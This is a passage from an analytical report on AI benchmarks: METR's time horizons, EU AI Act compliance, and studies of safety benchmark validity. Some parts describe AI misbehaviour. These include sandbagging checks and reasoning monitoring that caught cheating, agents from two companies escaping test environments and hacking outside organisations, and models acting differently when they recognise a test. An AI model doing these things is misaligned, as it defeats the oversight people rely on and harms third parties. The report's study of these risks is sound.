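More ambitious forecasts extend to tasks longer than any METR has measured. The writer Ramez Naam summarises influential forecasts, including the scenario *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, as implying that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. METR's January note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" because most projects of that length involve other people. METR's tasks don't, so the results don't show whether a model with a three-year horizon would need a manager. The note also points out that the AI Futures Project's model depends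 heavily on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. Changing that assumption moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

A forecast like this is an unsupported extension of the measure. It would become misuse if a government or company based policy on the predicted date without other evidence.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast relies mainly on evidence other than METR's time horizon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", and they urge a pause or a substantial slowdown. Their biggest source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential information from inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its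 historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

This evidence is more relevant to research speed than a time horizon is. METR explained in its January note that nobody can convert a horizon into a research speed-up without detailed data on how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. But outsiders can't examine the new evidence properly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anyone can re-analyse the published results behind the horizon chart, however, as ErnestScribbler did.

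### Official reports and public debate

The chart has also reached policymakers. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it "a key reference for the International AI Safety Report", the survey led by Bengio. Using the chart to inform governments about the direction of progress is a supported use, because the trend is the part of the work METR defends most firmly. Officials also need to know that the line describes mostly self-contained software tasks. A labour ministry that read it as a forecast for nursing or teaching would be relying on a claim METR explicitly denies.

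Press coverage often omits these details. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling is in task length, which can mean a large or small increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

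Specialists also misdescribe the measure. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's result as "based on the longest task that the model can complete". The model with a four-hour horizon in the earlier example would complete a fifth of 16-hour tasks and fail a fifth of one-hour tasks, so its longest success would be a poor measure of its horizon. Faisal's headline, that AI can now finish a week's worth of human work, omits both the 50% success rate and the kind of work.

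These misreadings can distort public debate, but they don't count as misuse of a benchmark because none of these publications used the number to make a decision.

### Ruling out loss of control

METR uses time horizons in decisions about risk as well as in research. It prioritizes measuring models when the result will help assess risks from autonomy, so this use is within the published purpose. A model that usually fails at tasks that take people a few hours is unlikely to manage a long, complicated project such as evading its developer's control. Similar reasoning is behind the use of coding tests as a sign of autonomy.

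METR assessed GPT-5 in this way before OpenAI released it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two further kinds of evidence that make the measured ability more trustworthy. An AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was "unlikely to be strategically underperforming". OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) sets out plans to study how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability.

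This use is well supported. METR identified ways its measurement could fail and checked for them, whereas xAI offered no evidence that its MASK limit was related to loss of control. The measure's main bias is that models tend to do better on tidy, automatically marked tasks than on real work, so a short horizon on METR's tasks is fairly good evidence that a model can't handle long, messy tasks.

The argument works only while the horizon is clearly short, because an evaluator has to use the top of the confidence interval to rule out an ability. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the interval reached 66 hours, so METR's result could not rule out a 50% chance of success at week-long tasks. Given METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, a developer could not treat a result in that range from the January task set as a reliable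 upper limit, and would be misusing it by citing it as proof of safety.

### Over-read, or the best measure available?

Critics argue that the chart has more influence than its evidence justifies. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic and calls the chart's popularity a sign of "how easily flawed research can win even expert assent". *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of the original tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those 14 tasks concerned cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies specifically train for. METR concedes part of this in its January note, since any task that a program can mark can also become training material.

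In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Faisal reports that, by Naam's calculation, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones.

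Naam's comparison is a strong warning against applying the horizon to everyday research work, but weaker evidence that METR's chart is wrong. He inferred the models' horizons from their scores on an index of other benchmarks instead of using horizons METR had measured for them, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. METR also expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a factor of 33 is surprising only to readers who thought the software horizon applied everywhere, as many evidently did.

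Defenders reply that the measure does something no ordinary benchmark can. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that it puts very different tasks into "a common currency", and that its clear trend suggests it measures something real. Cotra considers it the most useful way to make benchmark performance intuitive, and the AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's critical article, calls it the best benchmark available for extrapolation. Cotra works for METR and the AI Futures Project uses the data heavily, so both have a stake in the question. But the critics have not produced another public measure that covers seven years of models on one scale.

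The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Naam praises METR for working on the gap between benchmarks and real work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he told MIT Technology Review that the more creative evaluations in the November update were a welcome change. Naam mainly wants Anthropic and other developers to publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI has released, which would let outsiders check how well a model's horizon predicts its success on the work its developer gives it.

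## Benchmarks as evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 a regulator can demand the evidence. The Act calls for benchmarks in several places but doesn't name any, so developers and officials have to use tests that researchers built for other purposes or commission new ones. Some of the obvious candidates fit the Act's requirements very badly, but as of early December 2026 no public decision under the Act had relied on a benchmark score.

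### Where the Act calls for benchmarks

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used by schools and employers, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page does not define "appropriate", but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways of measuring these properties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the Act's legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to inform those benchmarks.

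A benchmark can provide good evidence of compliance with Article 15 if it resembles the work the system will do. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications can test it on applications like those its customers receive and count the errors directly.

Article 51 is harder to satisfy with existing tests. It determines which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. There are two routes:

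- The model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators judge this with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins the list with the model's size, training data, computing power, and types of input and output. The criteria also include benchmarks and evaluations, according to Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*.

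The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In practice, most classifications therefore depend on computing power. The law allows officials to classify a model by its benchmark scores, as the Stanford policy brief pointed out, but a model can exceed the computing threshold without anyone consulting a benchmark.

The Act's introductory Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This standard is close to what Messick meant by validity. If the Commission classified a model based on a score without evidence that the score predicts risk, it would be ignoring the Act's explanation of the rule.

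Article 55 requires the provider of a model that counts as a systemic risk to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises. Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, providers may use a code of practice to show that they comply. Providers that don't use the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

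According to Vanschoren, the third draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models listed benchmarks as an evaluation method alongside red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. It also required results to be accurate within the test, generalise to the real world and be reproducible by others. A refusal rate alone would not have met the requirement that results generalise.

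### What applies in December 2026

The Act's duties start on different dates. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. Another law firm, Garrigues, lists the new dates.

| Provision | Role of benchmarks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
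| Article 15, high-risk systems | The Commission encourages benchmarks, and providers state accuracy figures | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Article 51 and Annex XIII, classification | Can help show that a model carries systemic risk | Applies |
| Article 55, models with systemic risk | One of several ways to carry out the required evaluations | Applies, and the Commission can enforce it |

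The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

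The Commission can obtain access to models, so it need not accept a developer's scores without checking them. On 20 July it adopted rules for its own evaluations, which cover access through APIs, the connections that let outside software use a model (summarised in Sorainen, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, support this work (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

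### Sorting 194,955 questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked how well popular benchmarks cover the dangers that the Code tells developers to assess. The Code lists 13 capabilities, which are things a model can do, such as hacking or long-term planning. It also lists nine propensities, which are things a model tends to do, such as discriminating or inventing facts. The researchers worked in four steps:

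1. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and listed 23 commonly used benchmarks.
2. They selected five that seemed relevant to the Code and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions.
3. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity that each one tested. The researchers then tried three language models as judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely.
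4. Gemini labelled all the questions. It could give a question more than one label.

The table shows the number of questions that received each label, and the average share of a benchmark's questions that received it.

| Label | Type | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (inventing facts) | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.2% |
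| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | Propensity | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Processing several media, such as text and images | Capability | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-term planning | Capability | 851 | 3.0% |
| Tool use | Capability | 191 | 1.2% |
| Learning new tasks | Capability | 169 | 0.9% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Capability | 642 | 0.9% |
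| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Reasoning about itself | Capability | 11 | 0.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Propensity | 813 | 0.2% |
| Controlling physical systems | Capability | 277 | 0.2% |
| Power-seeking and resistance | Propensity | 15 | 0.1% |
| Offensive hacking | Capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats | Capability | 17 | 0.004% |
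| Autonomy | Capability | 5 | 0.002% |

No question received any of these five labels: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with other AI systems.

The shares for tool use and learning new tasks are recalculated from the paper's question counts because the figures Prandi and colleagues printed, 0.14% and 0.13%, do not match those counts.

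The figure of 61.6% for hallucination is easy to misread. It is the average of six separate percentages, one for each benchmark:

(35.8 + 6.9 + 83.0 + 74.1 + 76.6 + 93.4) / 6 ≈ 61.6

The last of these is for TruthfulQA (790 questions), and the one before it is for MMLU (115,700 questions). The average gives them equal weight. When all the questions are pooled, about 54% test for hallucination. The average is better for comparing benchmark makers' priorities, and the pooled figure is better for describing the whole collection.

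Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence the Code requires. They recommend that regulators ask for a range of evidence, including red-teaming and monitoring of models in use. They also suggest building new benchmarks around the Code's list.

### How an exam became a test of manipulation

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) shows how a benchmark can drift from its original purpose to a legal requirement. It consists of academic and professional exam questions in 57 subjects, and its design suits it to measuring knowledge. In the study, it became evidence about one of the four systemic risks that the Code requires developers to assess:

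1. A model answers an MMLU question incorrectly, for example by choosing the wrong date for a treaty.
2. The judge treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. On this basis it labelled 88,648 MMLU questions, or 77%, as tests of hallucination.
3. The Code does not specify which propensities contribute to which risks, so Prandi and colleagues drew up their own list. They linked hallucination to harmful manipulation.
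4. All the hallucination questions then counted towards coverage of harmful manipulation, which reached 88.2%.

The third draft of the Code described harmful manipulation as the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, particularly over several turns of conversation. A model that doesn't know the date of a treaty does not fit that description. Prandi and colleagues accept that MMLU tests hallucination only incidentally and does not separate a lack of knowledge from making things up. They still conclude from the 88.2% figure that the industry is well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotypes.

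Coverage looks very different if only the most directly relevant labels count.

| Systemic risk | Labels counted by Prandi and colleagues | As a share of all questions | Questions labelled with the danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion and deception |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
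| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

On the stricter count, the six benchmarks barely cover any of the four risks, including manipulation. The figures for loss of control are even weaker, because 813 of the 844 labels are for misalignment, and most of those questions test whether a model knows the ethical theories that appear in philosophy exams. A question with two labels can also be counted twice in the percentages.

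A developer that cited its MMLU score as evidence that its model was unlikely to manipulate people would be misusing the benchmark. Prandi and colleagues do not report that any developer has done this. They warn that a company could run many tests of bias and hallucination and call this extensive safety testing. Their own coverage figure for manipulation shows how easily testing can seem extensive.

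### How reliable are the near-empty categories?

Gemini agreed well with the human experts overall. Its Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. It found 76% of the capability labels the experts had given.

This check provides little evidence of how well Gemini recognised questions that belong under the rarest labels. If Gemini was roughly right that only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN threats, the experts' sample had about a 1 in 20 chance of containing even one of them. The zeros are still believable, because a model cannot evade oversight or copy itself by answering an exam question.

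The labels for Humanity's Last Exam are less believable. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the exam's questions as tests of hallucination, 1,852 as tests of harmful use of capabilities, and 1,855 as tests of unreliable performance. The almost identical counts suggest that Gemini applied all three labels together to most of the exam. Prandi and colleagues instead describe the exam as the only benchmark that meaningfully tests harmful use. The exam's labels also make up more than half of the apparent coverage of CBRN weapons, so even 1.7% is probably too high an estimate of that coverage.

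The choice of benchmarks had a larger effect on the results. Prandi and colleagues listed OpenAI and Anthropic as users of tests from SecureBio, the maker of the Virology Capabilities Test, but left those tests out of the study. They also left out coding tests, although both companies had used SWE-bench Verified to track autonomy. WMDP was not on their list. Adding its 1,273 biology questions would raise the number of questions on CBRN threats from 17 to about 1,290. The study therefore shows only that six well-known benchmarks neglect these dangers, although Prandi and colleagues sometimes write as if developers had no tests for them.

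They defend the selection by saying they wanted to compare the Code with the evidence companies commonly publish. They add that specialised testing by outside organisations is often confidential, so it does little for public accountability. This is a fair complaint about secrecy, but it does not explain why they left out tests that companies had publicly named.

Counting questions is also a poor way to measure coverage. The Virology Capabilities Test is small, but it provides more evidence about biological risk than thousands of general science questions would. A count like this one would give each of METR's day-long tasks the same weight as a multiple-choice question about common sense.

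Correcting these faults would not make the benchmarks usable as evidence of compliance. Better labelling would probably reduce their measured coverage of manipulation and CBRN weapons, and a wider selection would add tests that have their own validity problems.

### The study for the Commission's research centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, worked with the AI Office to organise six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. Vanschoren wrote the one on safety benchmarks. The JRC published it in 2025 with a notice that the study represents its author's opinion and not the Commission's position.

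Vanschoren asks whether safety benchmarks should help decide which models carry systemic risk. He thinks they should, as a supplement to tests of general ability. A very capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and a less capable one might still help with cyberattacks. A safety benchmark can test for such behaviour directly. He also finds that safety benchmarks are immature and cover the Code's four main risks unevenly:

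- **Cyber offence** has fairly mature tests, such as Meta's CyberSecEval.
- **CBRN weapons** are the subject of several testing efforts, some of which include models with their safeguards removed.
- **Harmful manipulation** is at an early stage. One of the tests he lists is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. He also lists TruthfulQA, although its one-sentence answers involve no persuasion.
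- **Loss of control** is at an early stage too. His only example is METR's time horizon, which does not test whether a model would resist its developer.

ForbiddenQuestions, another of his examples for manipulation, shows why a legal threshold is hard to set. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the share of answers rated unsafe varied greatly with the scorer. A regulator would have to specify the scorer as well as the questions, and explain why the scorer's criteria for "unsafe" matched the legal risk.

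Vanschoren also cites AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark on which many models fail more than 10% of the time. He considers this evidence that fixed tests already reveal important problems. A developer could reasonably use the result to find weaknesses, but classifying a model with it would need more justification, particularly since MLCommons prohibited people from using the benchmark's first version to judge a system's safety.

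He makes five recommendations:

1. Classify models using both their general capabilities and the harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal.
2. Fund new safety benchmarks for the Code's main risks.
3. Test in two tiers, with cheap capability tests for every model and detailed safety tests for those that pass a threshold or will work in high-risk fields.
4. Standardise how evaluators run the tests, and guard against developers who manipulate the results or make a model underperform.
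5. Appoint a group of experts to review and replace benchmarks. He suggests updating them about every six months.

The fourth recommendation addresses the incentive to score low on capability benchmarks. Developers advertise high scores, but a developer that wants to avoid the Act's duties for systemic risk benefits from a low one. This incentive applies mainly to models below the computing threshold, because the Act already presumes that models above it have high-impact capabilities.

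Vanschoren calls the first recommendation a "dual-trigger" framework but does not say whether a model would need to meet both conditions or only one. If it needed to meet both, a very capable model could avoid classification by behaving well on tests. That would conflict with Article 51, which treats high-impact capabilities as sufficient. If either condition were enough, a weak model that often produced abusive text might face duties meant for the most powerful models.

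The two tiers also conflict with his main reason for using safety benchmarks. He argues that a model with modest general ability can be dangerous, but most such models would never reach the safety tests. A small model trained mainly on virology could do badly on the general tests and still give expert advice about viruses. His first tier checks every model for signs of manipulation and loss of control, but not for knowledge of weapons. The virology model would receive detailed tests only if someone recognised that it was meant for a high-risk field. The tiers would still save money, since detailed testing of every small model would be very expensive.

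A companion study in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring general capability by using principal components analysis to combine scores from varied existing benchmarks into a few underlying measures. Ren and colleagues used much the same technique in *Safetywashing* to give each model a single capability score. Combining tests makes the result less dependent on the faults of any one test. But the combined score still measures ability, and under Recital 111 such tools should also predict risk.

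The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) describes a more sceptical review of benchmarks in general, in which the JRC's own researchers found that many do not measure what they are claimed to measure.

### Has an authority relied on a score?

Misuse is possible because the Act gives benchmarks a role in classification, although no one has yet shown which of them predict systemic risk. But no published fine, corrective order or classification under the Act has so far relied on a benchmark score.

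Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

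OpenAI and Anthropic face further questions because their AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organisations. Constantin reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

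*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly.

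These cases concern what the models did to real organisations, so the Commission does not need a benchmark to establish that something went wrong. In a case about risk assessment, it could still have to decide whether the companies' evaluations before the incidents were good enough. It would then have an early opportunity to say how much weight a benchmark score should carry.

The Commission would also need a way to check the scores. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. Rerunning a developer's tests would expose a false or selective score. The Commission would still need evidence from outside the test, such as laboratory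 trials or records of real incidents, to establish that an accurate score is informative about systemic risk.

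## How widespread the problem is and what benchmark makers have done about it

Case studies of well-known benchmarks and prominent companies do not show how common the same weaknesses are elsewhere. To find out, researchers have classified hundreds of safety benchmarks, collected published criticism, analysed scores statistically and interviewed developers. These studies measure weaknesses that make misuse easy, such as vague constructs and unstated limits, but none counts how often people misuse a score. Some benchmark makers have responded by keeping questions hidden, setting rules on use and creating a benchmark to assess other benchmarks.

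### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by hand. It compared the benchmarks with practice in safety engineering, where risk combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
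| Test only known, well-understood risks | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on a pass–fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges and not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish degrees of harm | 36 | 17% |
| Justify those degrees with a recognised source | 14 | 7% |

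The 34% figure is the most relevant to misuse. If a benchmark's makers do not state what they left out, a developer or regulator cannot easily tell whether a planned use falls outside the published purpose. Almost all the benchmarks (94%) come with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but it is usually a disclaimer. A regulator cannot work out which decisions the scores can support from a general warning that they are imperfect.

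Only two of the 210 benchmarks test for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Prandi and colleagues similarly found that six popular benchmarks contained no questions about evading human oversight. Using fixed data is less clearly a fault, because it lets researchers compare models on equal terms.

A pass–fail rate also omits how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real requests that are of that type:

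estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
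| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column follows from the formula. Yu and colleagues print the equivalent of 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, apparently because they multiplied each refusal rate by the other category's share. With the correct shares, two categories with similar refusal rates differ sixfold in how often the model would respond. That frequency does not measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than thousands about sexual content. The calculation also assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

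Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of conversations in which American teenagers ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a "Good" response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as great for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A school choosing between the two models needs the failure rate, while a regulator deciding which company to examine first would learn more from the estimate of total harm.

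The survey's totals are approximate because people had to judge how to classify each benchmark. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the totals as indicative trends.

### Ten years of criticism

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a sceptical review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, covers about 100 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on faults in benchmarks. The European Commission has publicised the review. The reviewers started with well-cited critical papers, then searched both the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. More than half of the papers they collected date from 2023 or later.

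The researchers grouped the criticism into nine overlapping problems: poor documentation, weak construct validity, neglect of social context, narrow scope, commercial incentives, gaming, uncritical adoption, saturation and unanticipated risks. Because they searched for criticism, their collection cannot show what share of benchmarks is faulty. It is more useful for explaining how tests come to be used for purposes they were not built for.

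A benchmark often becomes a standard without anyone deciding that it should. A company releases a popular model along with its score on some benchmark, and other researchers report the same benchmark so that they can compare their results. One study in the review found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from another field. Another compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted AI to do, and found no benchmarks for the tasks they most urgently requested.

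The review also describes an X-ray model that seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the collapsed-lung images in its data showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to recognise the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. A hospital would most want such a model for untreated patients, and the benchmark score overstated how well it would do with them.

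Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are currently ill-suited to be the only or main source of the assurances policymakers want. They warn regulators not to treat a high citation count as a reason to trust a benchmark. In their view, regulators need a standard way to assess whether a benchmark is trustworthy enough for a practical decision.

### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute tested whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,067 usable questions and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, using the same kind of formula that Stewart and colleagues applied to HarmBench.

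They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores, to look for a few hidden properties that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The table also shows how each group of benchmarks was scored.

| Factor, as the researchers named it | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
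| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging the scores hides this conflict. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would score 100% on those five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across the six.

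Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. A buyer looking for the safest model therefore has to decide first which kind of safety matters.

The evidence that there is more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for the factors' names. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests, which is not obviously connected to truthfulness. The three groups also match the three scoring methods exactly, so some benchmarks may be grouped together because their scorers make similar mistakes. This is a serious possibility, since the scorer mattered more than the requests in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the names as constructs and that they cannot tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

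The method also cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. About ten questions, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, gave a good estimate of its score on several benchmarks. But a short test that reproduces a benchmark's score has the same validity problems as the benchmark.

The same statistics can help detect a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a model fails easy questions and passes hard ones, something may be wrong even if its total score looks normal. When the researchers told models to be unusually cautious on some questions, this check caught at least 90% of those runs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to between 94% and 97%. Nobody has shown that the checks would catch a model trained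 to evade them.

### Five developers on their own benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and asked how they maintained their tests. Four had not updated their benchmarks since publishing them and had no plans to. One had intended to maintain his but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it.

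Some doubted that safety scores meant much. One said nothing clearly follows from a good or bad result, except that a company can declare its product fine. He thought companies often published safety benchmarks for publicity.

Developers also differed on how to handle disagreement among human judges. One working on mental health held repeated training sessions because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreement, since people in different places have different ideas of harm. If she is right, readers may be unable to tell whose judgement a single pass mark represents.

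The sample is small and may not be typical. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, and the participants may have wanted to appear competent. Most of the participants' benchmarks covered topics such as bias, toxicity and well-being, and none was listed as a test of weapons knowledge or autonomy. This may explain why the participants described industry as ignoring public benchmarks, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used public tests as evidence about dangerous abilities.

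### MLCommons' warning and its rules

MLCommons set unusually clear limits on its first safety benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) published more than 43,000 prompts covering seven of 13 types of hazard. They wanted feedback on their approach, and wrote that the benchmark "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They also withheld the names of the models they had tested, which reinforced the warning because nobody could use their results to choose between products. But anyone could download the prompts and software and test a named model themselves.

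Companies that published results had to follow several rules:

- They could not train on the benchmark, and had to retract their results if its data turned up in a model's training data.
- They had to give the version number and label results from outdated versions as obsolete and unfit for safety decisions.
- If they changed a model's system prompt or safeguards after the test, they had to present the new system as untested.

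MLCommons discouraged companies from tuning a model to refuse whole topics that the test covers. It could punish violations by restricting use of its trademarks, publicly correcting the record or permanently banning a system from the benchmark.

These are good rules, as several of the problems with MASK show. Under the rule on system prompts, a Grok model with an added instruction to be honest would count as a different system from the one customers use. The retraction rule is harder to apply because it depends on someone finding the leak, which is difficult for outsiders. It is unclear whether anyone ignored the warning about v0.5 or whether MLCommons has ever imposed a penalty.

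The benchmark's next version, 1.0, is instead meant to support real decisions, including whether a system is ready to deploy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). It covers 12 types of hazard, gives grades from Poor to Excellent and keeps its official test prompts hidden, with a separate set for practice. MLCommons kept most of the earlier rules but does not list retraction among its main policies.

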